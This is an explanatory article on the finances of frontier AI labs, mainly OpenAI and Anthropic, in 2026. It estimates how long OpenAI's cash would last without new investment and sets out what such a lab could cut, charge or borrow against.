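# What happens to a loss-making frontier AI lab if private funding dries up

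## What does it mean for a frontier lab's funding to dry up?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The two largest independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These labs have spent more on building models than customers pay for them, and outside investors have covered the difference. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. A lab in that position depends on someone being willing to invest again next year.

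No frontier lab has run out of money so far. OpenAI came closest in the autumn of 2026, when it sought $30 billion and had secured about $11 billion by early December. "Losing money" and "running out of funding" can each describe several situations, which need to be distinguished to understand that episode.

### How a lab earns and spends

A lab sells the use of its models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription, and businesses mostly pay by how much they use the models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access. Labs rent most of their computers from other companies, largely hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run the largest cloud data centres.

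A lab pays for chips, staff and failed experiments for months before it has a new model to sell, and then has a limited time to earn the money back before a rival releases something better. By then it is already training the successor, which usually costs more. Data centres also take years to build, so labs sign compute commitments (contracts to pay for computing capacity over future years) based on forecast revenue. A fast-growing lab can therefore be short of cash every year even if each model eventually earns back its cost.

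### Paper losses and cash burn

News reports use three different measures of a lab's losses, which can differ by tens of billions of dollars. The operating loss is the cost of running the business minus revenue, and it includes non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. The net loss also includes items such as interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period.

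Anthropic's 2026 results are an extreme example. The company published its finances for the first time on 26 October, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 billion. According to *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026), about $72.4 billion of the loss came from adjustments to the value of convertible instruments, which are investments that holders can swap for shares. When the company's value rises, those shares become worth more, and accountants record the increase as a cost to the company, although nobody pays anything. Most of the loss therefore came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*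 (Mowshowitz, 2026), which covers the same filing, put cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's net loss was still far larger than its operating loss in the third quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a nine-month net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion, which leaves a net loss of about $23 billion for July to September. The operating loss for that quarter was $567 million.

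OpenAI also had a large operating loss in the third quarter, about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

A lab's cash burn determines when it needs new money. Its runway, the time until the cash is gone, is the cash in hand divided by the monthly burn. A lab with $60 billion that burns $5 billion a month has a runway of one year. If nothing changes before the runway ends, the lab becomes insolvent, meaning it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A company can also be insolvent with cash still in the bank if it owes more than its assets are worth.

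### Where outside money comes from

Labs have mostly raised money by selling new shares privately, in "rounds", to venture capital firms, state investment funds and large companies. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion this way at a valuation of $965 billion. The valuation determines how much of the company new investors get for their money. For example, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the shares.

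A lab's funding has fully dried up only when it cannot raise enough money at any price its owners could accept. A lower valuation does not by itself leave a lab without funds. If OpenAI had to raise $45 billion, a full year's burn, at a valuation of only $300 billion, it would give up 15% of the company. Existing shareholders, including staff paid partly in shares, would hate that, but the company could still pay its bills.

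A company can also list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), after which anybody can buy its shares. Public markets have much more money to invest than private ones. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in its listing in June 2026. In exchange, the company has to publish its accounts and accept a share price that changes by the minute.

A lab can also borrow, but lenders want interest and repayment on fixed dates, which suits a business with steady income better than one that spends more than it earns. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

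Labs also raise money from their own suppliers. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that in one earlier set of OpenAI accounts, payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs. A supplier has a reason to invest that an ordinary fund lacks, since part of the money comes back to it as sales. But this also makes the funding less dependable in a general slump, because a chipmaker whose orders are falling has less to invest when its customers need it most.

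### Three ways for the money to stop

What a lab can do when investors turn away depends heavily on who else they have turned away from. Three cases are worth keeping apart:

- In a single-lab refusal, investors turn down one company and go on funding its rivals. The lab is in trouble, but it is surrounded by companies with the cash to buy it or to hire its staff.
- In a private-market closure, funds and companies stop buying unlisted shares while the stock market stays open. A lab can still list, provided that its accounts can stand publication and its owners will take the price the market offers.
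- In a general closure, nobody buys shares in any lab or lends to one. Likely buyers and suppliers are then short of money too, which leaves the richest technology companies and governments.

One case can turn into another. A listing that goes badly may put private investors off the whole industry, and the failure of one large lab could do the same.

In all three cases, the lab may be short of cash or short of a workable business. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 billion to train a model, which then brings in $6 billion a year for two years, net of running costs. The lab gets back $12 billion, a return of about 13% a year. If nervous investors start to demand 20%, the lab cannot raise the money, but the project is still sound, because an owner willing to accept a lower return could fund it and come out ahead. Now suppose that the model brings in only $4 billion a year.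 The lab gets back $8 billion of the $10 billion it spent, so the project would lose money even if the lab could raise capital at no cost. Rescuing this second lab gives it more time, which helps only if costs fall or customers start to pay more.

Outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of lab apart, because both burn cash. Which kind a lab is depends on how long its model would keep earning money if the lab stopped paying for a successor, and nobody can observe that while every lab keeps training new models.

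### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI raised money easily in the spring of 2026. Its March round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In June the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which it expected to complete within the year.

The first thing to be delayed was OpenAI's stock market listing. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of June the company was considering waiting until 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast, and Altman told *Fortune* that this made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle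 took the safety worries seriously but wondered whether fears about the future were easier to talk about than present concerns. Because the delay has two possible explanations, it is weak evidence on its own of what stock market investors would have paid.

The private round is better evidence. In mid-September investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). The company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In late October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and people close to the deal were calling the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Within a week it had also cut the amount to about $20 billion. Shares in AI companies were falling, and some investors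 had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed on a first $11 billion in early November, with the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the buyers. That is about three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. A few days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated a higher figure from CNBC. The lower figure is safer, because the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December, in a later report that drew on six people familiar with the fundraising. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors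 Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, meanwhile, made the largest stock-market debut on record. Reports of how much it raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, mostly because they count different things. The low figure is the basic offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. (AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) gives the same sum in Singapore dollars.) The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, so Anthropic received $91.6 billion.

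The company also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, on the same terms, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Anthropic (2026) announced a combined total of $119.5 billion when the sales closed on 20 November. About $117.6 billion of that was new money for the company, before fees.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). By early December its value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, less than it was worth at the offer price.

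### What investors objected to

OpenAI's case best fits the single-lab refusal, though even "refusal" is a little strong, because much of the argument was about price. Two investors told the Financial Times that unless the mood improved, OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion. The market had not closed to labs in general, since one lab had raised $119.5 billion there. Private investors had not withdrawn altogether either, since some of them had just bought $11 billion of OpenAI's shares.

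Investors complained mostly about OpenAI. They disliked how fast it was spending and found its accounts opaque, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). They also remembered that in September OpenAI had put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. They could then compare OpenAI with Anthropic, using Anthropic's published accounts. One investor in both companies said their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". A financial adviser reported that no wealthy clients wanted to join the funding round.

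OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. It forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027 while cash burn falls slightly, to $40 billion. If that proves right, OpenAI is a sound business that is short of cash. But its cash burn for 2026 is running about 80% above its earlier forecast, which gives investors some reason to doubt the new one. The investors' account is also open to doubt, because most of it comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, and anyone still deciding whether to buy gains from a lower price.

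The wider market mood also contributed to the outcome. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion that investors had first expected, and OpenAI had hoped to finish its round before Anthropic listed because the two draw on similar investors. Investors can thus refuse a lab partly because a rival has already raised money from them. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, told Xinhua that a sustained fall in Anthropic's shares could set off a broader reassessment of AI companies. That would bring investors closer to refusing AI labs in general rather than a single lab.

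### Which developers depend on outside money

OpenAI is the lab most clearly dependent on new funding, because it needs more money just to continue at its present rate. Anthropic's business took in slightly more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but the company has signed compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors provide more money.

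Google and Meta pay for their AI models out of advertising profits, so neither has a runway in the usual sense. Musk's xAI falls in between. It has had a parent company since early 2026, when it became part of SpaceX, but SpaceX has itself just turned to the stock market for $75 billion.

A lab inside a rich company such as Google doesn't depend on venture capitalists, but the company's management can cut its budget, and shareholders can press for that. HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that in the last week of October investors were asking whether the hyperscalers' spending on data centres and chips would ever earn an adequate return, and that several large technology companies gave capital spending figures or forecasts below analysts' expectations.

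## How long would the cash last, and what could be cut?

Without new investment, OpenAI would probably run out of cash between late 2027 and early 2029. The date depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows, and also on how much cash it has now, which it does not publish. Cutting costs would make the cash last longer, but computing power is one of OpenAI's largest costs, and the company has already agreed to buy a great deal of it for years ahead.

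### How much cash OpenAI has

The calculations below assume that OpenAI held $130 billion at the end of September 2026 and could spend all of it. That figure is probably a little high. If $13 billion of the $45 billion burn expected for 2026 falls in the last quarter, OpenAI had burned $32 billion by the end of September. To have $130 billion left, it would have needed about $40 billion at the start of the year and all of the $122 billion that investors committed in March. Investors often pay such commitments in instalments, so some of that money may not have arrived by then.

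The $13 billion for the last quarter is also an assumption. Splitting the year's burn evenly would give $11.25 billion a quarter, but OpenAI's spending "accelerated sharply" in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so a higher figure is safer. That leaves $117 billion at the end of 2026.

The calculations leave out the $11 billion from the autumn funding round, which investors wired on 6 November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Leaving it out makes a small allowance for a starting balance that may be too high. Including it would add one and a half to two months to each result.

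### If OpenAI's forecasts hold

OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which would leave it with $77 billion at the end of that year. The best available figure for later years comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. It put the company's free cash flow for 2026 to 2030 at negative $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on equipment and buildings, so a negative figure is close to what this reference calls cash burn.

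Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly. At that rate, $77 billion lasts a little over 14 months, until March 2029.

The even spread is a simplification, because a company on its way to profit would more likely burn the most cash in 2028 and the least in 2030. If OpenAI burned $90 billion in 2028, for example, it would run out of cash that November.

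The July total may also be out of date. The 80% overrun in 2026 implies that OpenAI once expected to burn only about $25 billion this year. If the July total included that lower number, and OpenAI doesn't offset the extra $20 billion by burning less later, the cash runs out about six weeks sooner. But OpenAI has also revised its long-range projections down. In May it expected to burn roughly $305 billion over the same five years.

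All of this relies on revenue tripling in 2027, from about $35 billion to about $105 billion. The 2026 figure looks solid, since OpenAI took in about $22 billion in the first three quarters and a fourth quarter at September's pace would add $12.5 billion. To reach $105 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027. It grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, by almost 50%, but slower in the second, by 18%, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

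### If revenue falls short

Suppose instead that OpenAI's revenue stays at September's annualised level of almost $50 billion. Investors had heard a higher figure a month earlier, but a source told Reuters that it came mainly from an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). The lower figure is therefore the right one to compare with OpenAI's own forecasts.

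At that level, OpenAI would take in $50 billion in 2027, $55 billion less than it expects. If its costs stayed as planned, its cash burn would rise by the same amount, to $95 billion, and the $117 billion would last about 15 months.

Some costs would probably fall with revenue, because a lab with fewer customers needs fewer computers. If 40 cents of cost disappeared with each lost dollar of revenue, OpenAI would save $22 billion, its burn would be $73 billion, and the cash would last about 19 months. The 40-cent figure is a guess that is hard to check against OpenAI's recent accounts, because they only show how costs change when revenue rises.

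In a milder case, OpenAI's revenue would grow by 18% a quarter from the $12.5 billion assumed for the last quarter of 2026, for a total of about $77 billion in 2027.

The table shows when the cash would run out in each case. The last column starts from $80 billion, in case OpenAI has much less cash than assumed. In every row except the first, burn continues at the 2027 rate until the cash is gone.

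| Revenue in 2027 | Burn in 2027 | Cash gone, starting from $117 billion | Cash gone, starting from $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | $40 billion | March 2029 | August 2028 |
| $77 billion, no savings | $68 billion | September 2028 | March 2028 |
| $50 billion, 40 cents saved per lost dollar | $73 billion | August 2028 | February 2028 |
| $50 billion, no savings | $95 billion | March 2028 | November 2027 |

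These are illustrations, and they leave out anything OpenAI might do in response. They also run until the cash reaches zero, which no sensible board would allow. OpenAI's costs, excluding stock compensation, were about $7 billion a month in the third quarter. With costs that high, it would have to act while it still had tens of billions of dollars in the bank.

### Why using less computing power may not save money

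OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Most are for compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. The total is about 19 times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

None of this appears as debt. A company that agrees to rent computers in 2029 generally owes nothing for them until the supplier provides them, so accountants record the agreement in the notes to the accounts, not on the balance sheet. OpenAI's balance sheet in March showed no borrowings and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. The company had spent only $46 million on equipment and buildings in the quarter, less than the software company Salesforce.

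How much OpenAI could save by using less computing power depends on the terms of its computing contracts. Many large supply contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it all. Suppose a lab rents $10 billion of computing power a year, and $8 billion of that is take-or-pay. If it cuts its use in half, its bill falls only to $8 billion, including $3 billion for computing power it doesn't use.

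OpenAI's contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $665 billion is fixed in this way. OpenAI has described its approach as flexible, writing in a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals". If that means OpenAI confirms each stage of a data centre separately, it could decline the later stages. Doing so would help more in 2029 than in 2027, because suppliers must already be working on most of the 2027 capacity.

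OpenAI has already tried announcing a smaller plan. In late 2025 Altman talked of $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years, and in February 2026 the company told investors it was aiming for around $600 billion by 2030. The figure in its July presentation was about $856 billion. Stan points out that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so some of the increase may come from a change in definition. Partners are also financing much of the construction, but they will expect OpenAI to repay them through rent, so their help mostly delays the cost.

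A lab with spare computers could also rent them out. The price would depend on why its funding had stopped. If investors had turned down only that lab, its rivals might want the extra capacity. If funding had stopped for every lab, they would all have computers to spare. The Information reported in early December that some Nvidia servers were already going unsold and that rental rates were falling. The remaining option is to ask suppliers for better terms. Their willingness to agree would depend on what they would lose if the lab failed.

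### What OpenAI could cut

To break even through savings alone in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have had to cut just over half of its adjusted costs. It had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its adjusted costs were $20.9 billion.

That adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that the Financial Times reported. The adjusted figure is more useful for working out what could be cut, because OpenAI saves no cash by issuing fewer shares.

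The best public breakdown of OpenAI's spending is for 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that about $19 billion of the $34 billion went on research and development, and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so paid for running the models and everything else.

**Marketing and side projects.** A company short of cash usually cuts these first. OpenAI could stop most of its advertising within weeks, and paying customers would hardly notice, though fewer new ones would arrive. Closing minor products takes longer and saves less, because their staff and computers often move to other work. It's also hard to tell in advance which products are minor. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised security model it released in early November, to businesses, and its business revenue doubled in the third quarter, yet the model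 might look like a distraction from ChatGPT. Eliminating all sales and marketing spending in 2025 would have closed less than a third of the $21 billion gap between OpenAI's costs and its revenue.

**Free use.** About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI could tighten their limits, or move them to a smaller and cheaper model, almost overnight. That would free up computers, but it would save cash only if OpenAI could use them to serve paying customers instead of renting more. It can do that while sales are growing fast, but if sales have stalled, the computers may sit idle.

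Most future subscribers also come from free users, who can leave at any time. Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected people on free services to switch to a competitor as soon as their usual chatbot added advertisements or usage limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*. When OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT in February 2026, many users were furious, but weekly users still rose to 1.2 billion. This is only a partial test of Mallaby's prediction, because tight limits would stop people from using the product rather than just annoy them.

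A hiring freeze stops costs from growing, but the savings build up over months, as people leave and aren't replaced. Layoffs save more, but the lab has to pay severance first. Staff will accept part of their pay in shares only while they believe the shares will be worth something. A lab that investors have publicly turned down may have to pay more in cash, so its wage bill could rise even as its staff shrinks. There is no public sign that OpenAI has started to economise in this way, and its overall spending sped up in the second half of 2026.

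**Research computing.** Labs run many small experiments to decide what to put into the next big model. They can stop these experiments at any time and use many of the same chips to serve customers. As with free use, the saving comes mainly from not having to rent more computers later. The cut is tempting because nobody outside the lab sees any difference for months, but the next model then arrives later or turns out worse than it would have been.

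OpenAI is also trying to spend less on each answer, which would be a less painful way to save. In June it presented Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom for running finished models. But a new chip costs money before it saves any, and a lab in a funding crisis may not have time to wait for the savings.

**Stopping work on new models** would save by far the most. Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, research and development accounted for nearly $12 billion of the $20.9 billion in costs, slightly more than the whole adjusted loss. OpenAI could therefore come close to breaking even if it only sold its existing models, as long as it could get out of paying for the computers it no longer needed.

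A lab that stopped releasing new models would probably soon lose customers to rivals that kept releasing them. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the quarter that ended with the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and by almost 50% in the next quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the launch. He also credited the company's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work app, so the new model wasn't the only cause.

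If OpenAI stopped training new models, how quickly it fell behind would depend on its rivals. If investors had refused only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would carry on training, and OpenAI's best model could look dated within months. If investors had stopped funding all the labs, others that depend on them would also have to slow down, so OpenAI would lose less ground, although Google and Meta could keep going.

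OpenAI could take a middle course, such as delaying a training run by a few months or building a smaller model. This seems more likely than a complete stop, because a lab that gives up on new models loses its main argument for why anybody should invest in it again.

### Higher prices and more advertising

Instead of cutting costs, a lab can bring in more revenue, and Anthropic's results suggest that a lab can get close to breaking even this way without leaving the frontier. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of its $17 billion revenue, even as it kept training new models. Before share-based pay and other adjustments, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue. The comparison with OpenAI isn't exact, because Anthropic counts all the sales cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

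Raising prices would be the fastest way for OpenAI to try to increase revenue. On revenue of $50 billion a year, a 20% increase would bring in an extra $10 billion if customers kept buying the same amount. If they bought a sixth less in response, revenue would not change.

OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Some of the customers it won must be sensitive to price, and they would be the first to leave if it raised prices. More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, and those that build their own software on its models can often switch to another lab's without rewriting much. A price increase would be easier to sustain if every lab needed cash at once and raised prices too. Google would then have to choose between raising its own prices and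 keeping them low to win customers.

Advertising is slower but has more room to grow. Altman once called it a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August, OpenAI's advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per non-paying user and about 2% of what OpenAI burns. Even ten times that amount would cover only a quarter of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

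OpenAI could also persuade more people to subscribe. The bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that doubling the share of users who pay, from 10% to 20%, could add $194 billion in revenue (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). A year later the share was about 8%. OpenAI has more subscribers than before because its number of users has grown a great deal, but it hasn't yet persuaded a larger share of them to pay.

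### How two earlier forecasts turned out

HSBC's figure was part of an estimate that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030, even if its revenue grew to more than $213 billion that year. The bank expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, including $620 billion in data-centre rent. OpenAI would have to fill the gap with new shares, debt or faster growth, and HSBC thought debt might be the hardest of the three.

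Since then OpenAI's March and autumn rounds have brought in $133 billion of commitments and cash, nearly two-thirds of the $207 billion shortfall HSBC estimated. But OpenAI's plans have also grown. If it began 2026 with about $40 billion and burns $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, it still needs roughly $105 billion after the money raised this year. That assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, the figure in the July presentation. If HSBC's lower revenue estimate is more accurate, the remaining gap is much larger. HSBC was right that OpenAI would need enormous outside funding, which mattered more than the exact size of the shortfall.

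In January 2026, Mallaby wrote in the New York Times that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months, or by about mid-2027. An earlier outside report had projected that OpenAI's annual cash burn would rise from $8 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2028. Mallaby argued that investors might not cover losses of that size until OpenAI became profitable, whereas older companies such as Microsoft and Meta could afford to wait for profits.

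OpenAI has spent faster than projected, passing the $40 billion expected for 2028 two years early. If it did begin 2026 with about $40 billion, it would have run out of cash in November without new investment, well before Mallaby's deadline.

He seems to have been wrong about the investors. In late February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment. At the burn it forecasts, OpenAI would now run out of cash by mid-2027 only if it ended this year with about $20 billion. But most of the new investment came from two of its suppliers rather than from ordinary investment funds. Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and both supply the computing power that OpenAI spends its money on.

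## Would lenders and suppliers keep a struggling lab alive?

OpenAI's suppliers would probably give it more time to pay, because they would lose years of expected sales if it closed. Banks and bond investors would do less, since a lab owns little that they could sell if it defaulted. The suppliers' help would last only as long as they could afford it, and Oracle, one of the most exposed, already has a credit rating one notch above junk.

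### What a lab can borrow against

A profitable company can borrow against its earnings, but a lab that is losing money has to offer lenders something else, such as a claim on its buildings or chips. A lender with such a claim is called a secured creditor. If the lab stops paying, the secured creditor can sell those assets and recover its money from the sale before other creditors get anything.

Chips are the most obvious security for a loan, but OpenAI can't pledge most of the chips it uses because it rents them. Chips also lose value as faster ones come out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab borrows $8 billion to help buy $10 billion of chips and repays the principal in equal instalments over five years. After two years it still owes $4.8 billion. If it then defaults and the chips sell for only $4 billion, the lender is $800 million short.

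How quickly this happens depends on demand for AI. In September 2026 Oracle reported that customers were renewing AI chip contracts at a 20% premium, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But by early December some new Nvidia servers were going unsold. Used chips would be worth least if labs closed across the industry, which is also when a lender would most likely have to sell them.

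Customer contracts are weak security for lenders. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or quit with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future sales, equal to four months of revenue at the pace of the first half of the year. The company is offering discounts for fixed multi-year deals, which would give lenders more to rely on but bring in less money per sale.

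A lab can't secure its debts with its own shares, because they would be worth little once it could not pay. An investor can borrow against its shares in the lab, though, as SoftBank has done with OpenAI. SoftBank sought $10 billion in April, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). By July lenders had cut the loan to $6 billion because they couldn't work out what the shares were worth, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. Ed Zitron, a longtime critic of AI companies' finances, later put the loan at $10 billion. Even $10 billion is only about a sixth of what SoftBank committed to OpenAI in the 2025 and March 2026 rounds.

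The last asset is the model itself, whose weights lose value as rivals release better models. A leak could suddenly wipe out most of their remaining value. A lender that seized the weights would also need computers and skilled staff to earn anything from them.

### What AI labs have paid to borrow

OpenAI is shut out of much of the bond market because it has no rating from the major agencies. Many insurers and pension funds buy mainly investment-grade debt, which means BBB- or better on S&P's scale. In September 2026, bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for that grade, according to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026).

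Smaller agencies have already issued ratings. AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate companies, rated Anthropic investment grade and OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). Kroll gave Anthropic a lower rating in June, BB+, which is one notch below investment grade. Anthropic had not given Kroll its cash flow, so the agency estimated it, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Managers of large bond funds still expected a rating in the BB range after Anthropic's record listing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). If they are right about Anthropic, which roughly breaks even, OpenAI is unlikely to get a higher rating.

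OpenAI has borrowed very little so far. In October 2024 nine banks gave it a three-year, $4 billion credit line at about 6% interest, according to CNBC's *OpenAI gets $4 billion revolving credit line on top of latest funding*. The banks asked for no security. But banks often offer cheap credit to companies whose stock-market listing they hope to run, so the low rate is weak evidence of how safe they thought OpenAI was. The whole $4 billion would cover about a month of OpenAI's current cash burn. Unless the banks extend it, the line ends in October 2027, a month before the earliest date in the table above.

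Anthropic has borrowed far more, mostly by relying on its suppliers' credit. A rating on chip debt can rest on the borrower, the contracts the chips will serve or the supplier (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). In Anthropic's first large deal, worth $35 billion, a separate company borrowed the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed most of the debt, and that part paid 5.75% interest. Another $4.4 billion depended on Anthropic's own credit and paid about 8.5% (许, *Anthropic信用评级曝光*). That rate is higher partly because these lenders are repaid last. A later deal of about $60 billion has a similar structure.

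Meta has used its own credit in the same way. S&P considered Meta's Hyperion data-centre project in Louisiana fairly risky but rated the debt A+ because Meta backed it, The Information reports.

Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic postpone up to $42 billion of chip rent by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). After three years, $10 billion of postponed rent becomes about $13.1 billion at 9%, or $14.7 billion at 13%.

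Banks have also given Anthropic a $15 billion credit line, but it is secured. They will release the security if at least two of the three major agencies rate the company investment grade, according to 董 (2026) in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*. Anthropic got these terms while it was growing fast and investors were eager to own it. A struggling lab would have to pay more to borrow, and might not be able to borrow at all.

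### How a rescue outside court would work

A lab that can't pay everyone can ask its creditors to accept less than it promised them. Take an invented lab with revenue of $8 billion a year, which pays $10 billion for computing power and $3 billion for everything else. It burns $5 billion a year, and no investor will cover the difference. A rescue might go like this:

1. The lab pays its suppliers later. If they wait six months, the lab has an extra $5 billion to use in the meantime, but it still owes the money. OpenAI may already have some of this freedom, since Zitron writes that it can take 360 days to pay CoreWeave, a specialist data-centre company.
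2. It buys less computing power, or pays less for it. Cutting the bill from $10 billion to $6 billion reduces the annual burn to $1 billion. Some contracts leave room for this. About $186 billion of Anthropic's $901 billion in commitments is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital.
3. Suppliers swap the $5 billion of postponed bills for shares. That clears the debt, but the existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company.
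4. A new lender covers the remaining $1 billion a year. It will usually insist on being first in line for repayment, and any secured creditor with an earlier claim on the same assets has to agree to that.

OpenAI would have an advantage at the last step because it had no borrowings in March, which would leave few earlier lenders who could object. But it would find it harder to offer the new lender a first claim on valuable assets.

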